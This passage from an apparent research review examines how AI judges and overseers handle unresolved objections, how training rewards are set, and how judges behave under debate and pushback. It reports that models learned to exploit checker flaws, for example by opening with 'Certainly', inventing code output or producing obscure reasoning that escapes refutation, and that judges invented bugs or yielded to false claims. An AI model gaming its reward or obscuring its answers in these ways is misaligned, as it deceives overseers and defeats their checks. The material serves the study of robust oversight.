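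*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops this idea for evaluations in which AI ratings are cheap and expert ratings are expensive. An AI system rates many cases, experts rate a planned sample, and statistical methods for missing data combine the two. The number of expert ratings needed depends on how well the AI ratings predict the experts' ratings. The paper cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, where 1 is perfect agreement.

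### When the next reviewer cannot tell either

Cases that are hard for an AI judge are often hard for people too. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each chatbot comparison in a sample. On average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on cases their system decided, compared with 82% on cases where it abstained.

Passing the case to another AI judge may not help. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap AI service rules on the cases it is confident about and a stronger judge takes the rest. On 69 disputed items from a test of AI judges, human adjudicators sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with the cheap service on one, so a stronger judge can be well worth consulting. But when the judges assessed prose without a reference answer, all performed close to chance and still reported high confidence, so a system that escalates only uncertain cases would keep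 most of those mistakes.

The next judge may also repeat the first one's mistake. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that a judge with a different name or different instructions may in effect be a copy of the judges already consulted. Pavlíček and colleagues similarly found that Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

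Every escalation rule needs a final default for cases that come back undecided. The Tribunal abstained on 132 claims. Defaulting to "not enough information" gave the right verdict on 34 of them, while defaulting to the single judge's original verdict gave the right verdict on 63.

The overseer can set the final default with the usual threshold, A/(A + R), but should estimate the probability that a change is right from past cases that came back undecided. Suppose the specialists settle 45 of the 60 payment changes the team sends them and return 15. The threshold for payment changes is 67%. If about 80% of past returned changes (12 in 15) later proved right, the team should accept the returned changes. If only about 53% (8 in 15) did, it should reject them, even though 70% of all the payment changes it sent were right.

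### Discarding uncertain proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek needed a large number of AI-written proofs with reliable grades so that it could train a better AI proof checker. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how they automated the grading. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a broadly sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. The procedure has five steps:

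1. The AI checker analyses the proof n times independently. Each analysis lists any problems and gives a score.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the system makes m further assessments of whether the problem is real and justifies the score. This is called meta-verification, and an analysis counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm it.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof receives that score.
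4. If none of the n analyses found a genuine problem, the proof receives 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to human experts.

Shao and colleagues do not give the values of n, m and k. They say that automatic grading entirely replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training, which implies that they discarded the uncertain proofs in those rounds.

Taken literally, the rule can leave a proof ungraded even when the system has confirmed a problem. Suppose meta-verification rejects one analysis that scores the proof 0 but confirms three that score it 0.5. No valid analysis supports the lowest score, so the proof doesn't receive a grade.

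After Shao and colleagues used meta-verification in training, the average quality score of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. However, the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the checker had trained on its feedback. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no figure.

Discarding uncertain proofs can remove the most useful ones. The table assumes that the system analyses each flawed proof eight times and needs two valid analyses to grade it as flawed. It also assumes that the analyses are independent, that every analysis that finds the flaw gives the same score, and that meta-verification is always right.

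| Chance that one analysis finds the flaw | Graded as flawed | Discarded | Graded as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 30% | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% | 38% | 43% |

The system would grade nearly all the obvious flaws correctly and discard more than a third of the subtlest ones. It would give the wrong grade to about 70% of the subtlest ones it kept. This matters because Shao and colleagues wanted hard-to-check proofs for the checker to learn from. With 64 analyses instead of eight, the system would correctly grade 99% of the subtlest flaws, but only if the analyses were independent.

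Dropping unresolved cases can also distort a comparison between models, as it could in Marro and colleagues' ranking. Suppose two models each give 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Objections stay unresolved against 120 of each model's right answers, 60 of the first model's wrong answers, and 150 of the second's. If the evaluator drops all the unresolved cases, the first model appears to be 83% accurate and the second 93%. Both are actually 80% accurate, but the second model's errors are harder to confirm, so more of them are dropped.

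An evaluator can avoid this by reporting a range. Counting every unresolved answer first as wrong and then as right gives an accuracy of 68% to 86% for the first model and 68% to 95% for the second, so the data don't show which is better.

### Blame and delay

Reviewers may abstain to protect themselves. If a manager blames them for wrong verdicts but never for declining to rule, a reviewer who is 95% sure still has a reason to decline. The case then goes to someone else who may have the same incentive. Asking reviewers to explain, when they decline, what evidence or expertise would settle the case makes declining less easy and gives the next reviewer a place to start.

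Managers should also count how often each reviewer declines a case. A high rate doesn't prove a reviewer is avoiding blame, because some reviewers receive harder cases. Giving two reviewers random shares of the same queue makes the comparison fairer.

Delay can turn an abstention into a rejection. If the software team held all 180 changes each day for its specialists, the queue would grow by 120 a day. After ten working days, 1,200 changes would be waiting, and the specialists would need another 20 working days to clear them even if no more arrived. Most authors would have abandoned or rewritten their changes by then. Rejecting a day's payment changes loses 210, compared with 180 for accepting them, so for those changes the delay would be worse than no review.

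Anyone who puts a case on hold should therefore set a deadline and say which verdict will apply if the objection is still unsettled by then. The payroll company could hold the rewritten program until the end of the month and then reject it by default, because the old program still pays people correctly. If a change in tax law had broken the old program, the company would need an earlier deadline, and accepting the rewritten one might be the better default.

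## Choose the reward for an unresolved answer in training

In training, the overseer's verdict becomes a reward, which makes some kinds of answer more common. A default verdict can therefore change the answers a model gives, so the developer has to decide how much to reward an answer when an objection to it stays unresolved.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries the same problem several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, then compares each attempt with the others:

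advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantage is about 1.7 for each of the two and about −0.6 for each of the rest. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

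The formula depends on the reward and not on whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer that earns a 1 becomes more likely, just as a right one would. If the developer gives a 1 to every answer with an unresolved objection, anything that tends to leave objections unresolved, such as a missing calculation or an undefined symbol, may become more common. This can happen even if nobody tells the model about the default.

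### Three rewards for the same verdicts

Suppose the overseer refutes some answers, clears others of every objection, and leaves the rest unresolved.

| | Refuted | Cleared | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Right answers | 5% | 80% | 15% |

A simple measure of how well a reward separates right answers from wrong ones is Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

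Here the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that earn the reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that don't. J is 1 if the reward is always correct, 0 if right and wrong answers earn it equally often, and negative if wrong answers earn it more often.

| Treatment of unresolved answers | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward them | 40% | 5% | 0.55 |
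| Withhold the reward | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Leave them out of training | 14% | 6% | 0.80 |

Leaving unresolved answers out of training gives the highest J, but the model then learns from only 70% of its wrong answers and 85% of its right ones.

Changing from withholding to rewarding gives the reward to another 15% of right answers and another 30% of wrong ones, so J falls by 0.15. Withholding therefore gives a higher J than rewarding exactly when unresolved objections are more common against wrong answers than against right ones. The share of all answers that are right and how bad each mistake would be don't affect this comparison. An overseer ruling on finished answers has to consider both, which is why accepting was better in the earlier 1,000-answer example, where the two kinds of mistake were equally bad, even though the rates of unresolved objections were the same as here.

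*Checking the Checkers*, which surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites one in which most of the answers that AI checkers disagreed about were wrong. This alone is not a reason to withhold the reward from disputed answers, because it may only mean that most of the answers overall were wrong. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the checkers disagree about 70 wrong answers and 30 right ones. They then disagree about 15% of the right answers but only 9% of the wrong ones, so rewarding disputed answers would give a higher J than withholding the reward.

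Leaving unresolved answers out of training lets a wrong answer escape any penalty if it is hard enough to check, as in a ranking that drops unresolved cases. J doesn't measure this drawback. Limited evidence on leaving answers out comes from answers cut off at the length limit. According to *Checking the Checkers*, penalising these answers adds noise to the reward, and leaving them out helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

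### How J affects the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what happens when a checker makes random mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, GRPO changes p at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the model makes fewer errors over time. If J is zero it doesn't improve, and if J is negative it gets worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that random mistakes with a positive J slow training down without changing where it ends. This no longer holds if the developer also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, because the model then settles at an error rate that depends on J.

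Since the formula divides J by σ, a higher J doesn't always mean faster learning. The table gives J/σ for the example.

| Share of attempts that are right | Reward unresolved answers | Withhold the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 1.79 | 1.58 |

Withholding the reward for unresolved answers is much better on hard problems. On problems the model nearly always gets right, rewarding them is slightly better, because nearly every attempt then gets a reward of 1 and the few refuted ones stand out. This difference matters little in practice, since the model has few errors left to correct on those problems. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, J alone determines the direction and strength of the signal.

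### When a model learns to trigger the checker's mistakes

Random mistakes by a checker are the least harmful kind, because a model can't learn to cause them. But a real checker tends to make the same mistake whenever an answer has a particular feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such mistakes to a correct checker, then used the altered checker to train two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with the unaltered checker raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

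| Planted mistake | What the models learned | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | To use a different format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in English | Qwen answered in Chinese; OLMo added repeated words that fooled the language detector | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | To start with "Certainly" and reason much as before | Plateau |
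| Accepts any answer containing "python" | To write Python-like code and invent its output | Collapse |

Rejecting right answers did less lasting damage because the models could avoid the rejections and still had to get the sum right. When the checker accepted wrong answers, the models could earn the full reward without solving the problem. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

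Egashira and colleagues calculated what they call the conditional advantage to explain why two equally irrelevant words had such different effects. This is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under a correct checker. If it is negative and the trigger is already common, training reinforces a habit associated with wrong answers, and accuracy collapses. If it is negative but the trigger is rare, the trigger tends to die out. If it is positive, the habit is associated with right answers, so accuracy stalls below its potential but doesn't collapse.

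The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the models' final accuracy. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, above or below. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept only those on one side, it made fewer mistakes at first, but final accuracy was lower, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate.

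Similar failures have occurred without planted mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* describes one experiment in which an AI judge tended to accept answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers.

Using a trusted checker occasionally can help. Egashira and colleagues found that training that would have plateaued was mostly just delayed when they used a correct checker on every tenth step. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. The models usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

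### Whether false positives do more harm than false negatives

If false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J, that is another reason to withhold the reward. To test whether they do, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. They added random errors to the unit test results and ran each setting five times.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved at the first attempt |
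|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model solved about 12.8% of problems before training. With J at 0.3, it gained 3.2 percentage points when all the mistakes were false negatives and 1.8 points when all were false positives.

The experiment is weak support for a general rule, because it compares two settings for one model. It may show only that false positives do more harm while a model is still usually wrong. Under Rad and colleagues' own formula, on a problem that the model gets right 13% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 with false negatives only and 0.7 with false positives only, so false positives slow learning more. The two values are equal when the model is right half the time, and above that false negatives slow learning more. Rad and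 colleagues say that the result supports their theory of the late stage of training, but that theory predicts that errors eventually disappear faster when there are no false negatives.

### Results that point the other way

Some models learn well even when many of their training rewards are randomly wrong. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on programming problems and sometimes reversed the test results of all 16 attempts at a problem. Reversing them 20% of the time lowered the average score by less than one percentage point, though the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Scores fell substantially once the rate reached 40%.

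Reversing a whole group is a mild mistake. It turns every advantage into its opposite, so if this happens 20% of the time, the average signal still points in the right direction at 60% of its normal strength. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of individual attempts, a rate of 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Models also differ in how well they tolerate such mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports a study in which one model scored 72% on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without mistakes, while another collapsed at 30%.

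Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately and found no general preference between false positives and false negatives. But their method couldn't have found one. A "false negative" gave every attempt at a problem the lowest score, and a "false positive" gave every attempt the highest. Either way, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, so swapping the two rates makes no difference apart from a small effect of a penalty for badly formatted answers.

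The tests with AI judges are closer to real use, although each was run only once. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, where the score later fell to 0.652. Both judges accepted more than 90% of right answers, but a larger share of the answers the smaller judge accepted were wrong. The experiment can't show whether this caused its lower scores, since the judges differed in other ways too.

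The best evidence that false positives can be harmless comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with a replacement set (about a hundred per task). The original tests passed many more wrong programs and inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points, and any loss from training with the original tests was at most about 0.75 points, with 95% confidence.

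The model apparently didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. The false positive rate was about the same at the start and end of training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. These programs failed in many different ways, so there was no single pattern to reinforce. Zhang's audit also found that only about 48% of the programs counted as false positives were really wrong. The result comes from small models trained for 400 steps, and models that are larger or trained for longer might learn to exploit the tests.

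These findings fit the main conclusion of *Checking the Checkers*, that the damage depends mostly on whether the model can find and reproduce a mistake. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In one experiment, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a math test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but J was zero for the random rewards, so a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the checker's accuracy.

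### What this suggests about unresolved objections

All these studies used tasks with known answers, which let the researchers tell when a checker was wrong. None trained a model on objections that nobody could settle, so applying their results to such objections is an inference.

An overseer is more likely to be undecided when the reasoning is long, unclear or unfamiliar, and a model can learn to produce reasoning like that. Rewarding unresolved answers may therefore reward obscurity. Suppose training makes wrong answers harder to check, so that the overseer refutes only 5% of them instead of 60% and leaves 85% unresolved. If unresolved answers earn the reward, the false-positive rate rises to 95% and J falls from 0.55 to zero. If they don't, J stays at 0.70, because refuted and unresolved answers earn the same. An obfuscated argument would be especially dangerous under the lenient rule,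 because it can earn the full reward even though every step is clearly written.

Withholding the reward instead risks discouraging the model from solving hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checker that had no reference answers and rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and each has a 10% chance of being right. If the overseer clears 80% of right answers, there is a 49% chance that at least one right attempt earns the reward. If the overseer clears only 20%, the chance is 15%, so the model usually learns nothing from the right answers it finds. It may also learn to prove a weaker statement that the overseer can check. But some of this pressure is useful, because the model can also avoid unresolved objections by explaining its answers better.

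Withholding the reward is the better starting point when wrong answers attract more unresolved objections, but the developer should keep measuring throughout training, not just before it. As the model that wrote the answers improved, the share of wrong answers that the checker caught without reference answers fell from 68% to 17%. If some training problems have known answers, the developer can track the rate of unresolved objections separately for right and wrong answers. A rising rate for wrong answers suggests that the model is learning to be obscure, and a rising rate for right answers suggests that the overseer can no longer keep up. The rates may differ on problems without known answers, which are probably harder.

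### Appeals against a negative verdict

A developer can have a second checker review answers that were denied a reward, which recovers some correct ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in mathematics in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. A simple program compared each final answer with the reference answer, and a small AI model reviewed the rejected answers in case the program had missed an equivalent form, such as 12/36 for 1/3. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across six tests.

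| Trained model | Program only | AI judge for all answers | Program and appeals | Program, appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone improved the result for only one of the four models. A likely reason is that the AI reviewer also accepted some wrong answers that the program had correctly rejected. In another study, covered in *Checking the Checkers*, appeals to the same kind of reviewer added 2.6 to 2.8 points, so the benefit seems to depend on the setting.

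How accurate the reviewer must be depends on which answers are appealed. In the running example, if the developer withholds the reward from unresolved answers, 20% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones go unrewarded. Appealing all of these raises J only if the reviewer is more than 4.5 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Appealing only the unresolved answers, which are 15% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, raises J only if the reviewer is more than twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. With a reviewer who accepts 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, appealing every unrewarded answer would lower J from 0.70 to 0.64, while appealing only the unresolved ones would raise it to 0.73.

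The reviewer also has to make different mistakes from the first checker. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes. If n judges are equally correlated, with correlation c, a standard formula gives n/(1 + (n − 1)c) effective votes. Nine judges count as two if c is about 0.44, and at that correlation a hundred would count as fewer than 2.3.

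The correction in the last column did better than the program alone for all four models. Cai and colleagues use the appeals to estimate the false-negative rate, then replace the usual advantages with fixed weights. If the rate is 20%, accepted answers get a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones get −0.8. A right answer's weight then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so wrongful rejections no longer make right answers less likely on average. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, a wrong answer's weight averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J, so the model improves by becoming less likely to give wrong answers.

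This correction would be harder to use for unresolved objections, because estimating the false-negative rate requires a reviewer who can recognise right answers among those the overseer couldn't judge. It can also fail if mistakes follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* reports that it didn't work when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's errors, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

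Appeals against negative verdicts can't correct a reward for a wrong answer that the overseer accepted. A developer worried about false positives also needs to review some accepted answers or check the objections, as DeepSeek did with meta-verification.

### Giving part of the reward

If an unresolved answer earns a reward w between 0 and 1, the average reward for right answers exceeds the average for wrong ones by 0.70 − 0.15w in the example, so any partial reward narrows the gap. But it also makes the rewards less variable, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation can still rise. On a problem that the model gets right half the time, a reward of about 0.3 raises this ratio from 1.41 to 1.46. This small gain makes sense because an unresolved answer to such a problem is right a third of the time, compared with 8% of refuted answers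 and 89% of cleared ones.

A study summarised in *Checking the Checkers* gives some support for using weak evidence this way. Researchers trained models to agree with the most common answer among their own attempts, and used a checker to give some votes more weight. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the checker accepted were right, but weighting the votes still worked better than counting them equally for all 15 combinations of model and test. Using the same checker to discard answers made the results worse.

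A partial reward also risks encouraging the model to obscure its weakest answers. With w = 0.3, a wrong answer in the example earns 0.19 on average, but it would earn 0.30 if the model could make it impossible to check. A right answer earns about 0.85, so obscuring it would reduce the reward.

### Rewarding the model for admitting uncertainty

The developer could instead give the partial reward only when the model says it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state falsehoods partly because training and testing reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several well-known tests that score answers this way, including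 GPQA, MATH and SWE-bench. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main existing tests are scored, because developers will keep optimising for those even if researchers add separate tests for false statements.

One alternative is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c, and "I don't know" earns 0, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This is the same as the threshold A/(A + R) with A = c and R = 1. With c = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

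The scoring becomes less reliable when the overseer can't always tell which answers are right. Suppose the developer gives no reward for unresolved answers and 0.3 for "I don't know". If the overseer clears 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, an answer with probability s of being right earns 0.10 + 0.70s on average, so answering is better when s is above about 29%. On harder problems, the overseer might clear only 25% of right answers and the same 10% of wrong ones. An answer would earn at most 0.25, and the model would do better by saying "I don't know" even if it were certain. The reward for admitting uncertainty therefore has to stay below the share of right answers that the overseer clears on the hardest problems, or the model will learn to give up on those problems.

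A model can also state how confident it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a training method that combines the usual reward with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between stated confidence and the result. A model that states a confidence of q earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability s of being right, the average reward is highest when q = s, where it equals s². The model therefore earns more by finding better answers and by reporting its confidence honestly. The paper reports that the method improved accuracy and made the stated confidence more reliable.

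If the overseer makes mistakes or can't decide, the model would learn to predict the verdict instead of the truth. In the example, if the developer withholds the reward for unresolved answers, a model that is certain its answer is right should state a confidence of 80%, because the overseer clears 80% of right answers. If unresolved answers earn the reward, the model should state 95% for an answer it is certain is right and 40% for one it knows is wrong. Anyone who later uses these figures to decide whether to accept an answer needs to know which default the developer used in training. For example, if the developer withheld the reward, a stated confidence of 45% would mean a 50% chance that the answer is right.

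## Test how the overseer behaves when it cannot tell

An organisation can adopt the rule "reject if unresolved" and still have an overseer who accepts most of the answers they can't judge. Elasky and colleagues instructed AI judges of computer programs to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, and to call a program wrong only if they could give an input on which it failed. One judge still rejected a correct program that both the model and the critic had endorsed. It claimed that the program corrupted a list whenever a variable equalled −1, although the line above prevented that. It also worked through one of the problem's examples twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

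The instruction made no difference because the judge treated the bug it had invented as proof. A written default applies only when the overseer recognises that it can't tell. Otherwise the verdict depends on the overseer's leanings, so anyone who relies on a default needs to measure those too.

These leanings can change with the material the overseer reads. In one part of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers that a stronger model, Opus 4.6, gave to 119 logic puzzles. The table shows the published error rates converted to shares of the 72 right and 47 wrong answers.

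| What the judge received | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 35% | 40% |
| The answer and the model's defence of it | 4% | 70% |
| The answer and a debate between the model and a critic | 1% | 47% |

When the judge saw only the answer, it made both kinds of mistake about equally often. After the model defended its answer, the judge behaved as if its default were to accept.

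### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge that is weaker than the model under review. A model proposed a solution, and a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. Both argued for their views in two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model ruled on the solution. For comparison, the judge also ruled after "consultancy", in which the model defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to show which programs were right, and 120 puzzles that require finding the rule behind a set of coloured grids.

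The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 74% of answers were right, a judge that accepted every answer would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

| Model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | Judge did its own checking |
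|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

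The arrows show the change from consultancy to debate. In the three successful pairings, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections changed by less than three points. The drop in false acceptances is larger as a share of wrong answers, because only a quarter to two fifths of the answers were wrong. The first judge in the table, for example, went from accepting about 61% of wrong programs to about 33%.

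The changes in the other two pairings could easily be chance. But the experiment could have missed an improvement of about three to five points there, so it doesn't show that the critic had no effect.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, scores in the successful pairings were statistically indistinguishable from those with a full debate, and the judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers. Removing the speeches also cut the estimated cost per case in the first pairing from about 6 cents to 2. This result concerns rulings on finished answers, so the speeches might still be useful for training a model.

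For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the speeches changed which mistakes it made. They moved 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way. False acceptances rose from 11.1% of all answers to 14.9%, and false rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. The total error rate stayed between 22% and 23%, so an organisation that checked only the judge's accuracy would have missed this change. If a false rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a false acceptance as a loss of 10, the loss per 1,000 answers rises from 1,224 to 1,565.

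### When a critic's objection helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is without the critic, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking the critic's word for them.

The first condition can fail even when checking an answer is easier than producing one. All five of the stronger models were better at checking answers than at solving the problems, including the two whose critics didn't help.

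In one successful case, a program had to build a tree from n connected points, given the sum of the sizes of all its branches. The program rejected a requested sum only if it was below n or above a certain maximum, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge repeated the examples from the problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge checked this by working out for itself that a tree with three points has a sum of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. It then wrote a new test with an impossible sum, which the program failed.

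In another case, a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when it should have printed 1. The critic identified this input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for an input of 0 and printed 1. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

The evidence for the two conditions is limited. Both failed in the same two of only five pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis, not an established law. The figures for checking come from one AI reviewer, which read 51 to 89 correct verdicts for each figure in the programming tasks. No person has tested its reliability. But gpt-oss-20B's drop from 82% to 31% is much larger than the margin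 of error of about 10 to 13 points on each figure.

Even a judge that checks the critic's claims may repeat the critic's mistakes. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within three points of their critics' scores. Most of the critics' mistakes were failures to notice an error, and adding a judge did little to correct those failures.

### AI judges that give way to a challenge

An AI judge can also lean towards whoever challenged it last. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. About half of the original answers were right, and whenever the original was wrong, the challenge gave the right answer. The last column of the table shows what the accuracy would be if exactly half of the original answers were right.

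| How the model received the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, with a request to choose | 31% | 56% | 62% |
| Follow-up message with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61% |
| Formal follow-up message with only the other answer | 16% | 32% | 58% |
| Follow-up message such as "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% | 59% |

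Accuracy hardly varies, but the share of right answers abandoned ranges from 16% to 76%. A blunt assertion with no reasons persuaded the models more than a full argument did. Seven of the eight models gave way less when they compared the answers side by side, but GPT-4o mini gave way more. The models were judging their own answers to multiple-choice questions, so the figures may differ for a judge who reviews another model's proof.

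Newer models have the same weakness. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on judgements such as whether a text was harmful or whether an AI had written it. Repeating the question or making irrelevant changes to it altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted pushback altered 25% to 71%, and an AI persuader that adapted its arguments altered 62% to 91%. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary cases, because the researchers chose cases that judges were likely to be uncertain about.

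The most effective opening message, a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge, immediately changed about 27% of verdicts. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent model when the researchers only repeated a question, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Asking a judge the same question ten times is therefore a poor test of whether it will keep its verdict under pressure.

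Most of the changes replaced a right verdict with a wrong one, but the judges did not necessarily give way more readily when they were right, since most of their first verdicts may have been right. Kim and Khashabi's separate rates for right and wrong answers are more informative, and they show that models abandoned wrong answers more often.

Not every judge leans towards the critic, since Qwen3-4B moved towards the model after hearing both sides. An organisation can reduce the effect of pushback by giving the judge the answer and the objection together in a new session, as Kim and Khashabi recommend, and by not letting either side argue with the verdict. It still has to test its judge to find out which way the judge leans.

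### People who check an AI's answer

People can be biased towards an answer simply because they have seen it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

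The participants were right 73% to 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every answer. After their research they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a later group that was paid $15 for each right answer. GPT-4 wrote research questions to help half of the participants check its answers, but the questions didn't improve their accuracy.

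Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one minor claim in GPT-4's answer may have become more confident in its conclusion. Misleading information online could have had a similar effect. Participants' research did help somewhat, because they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

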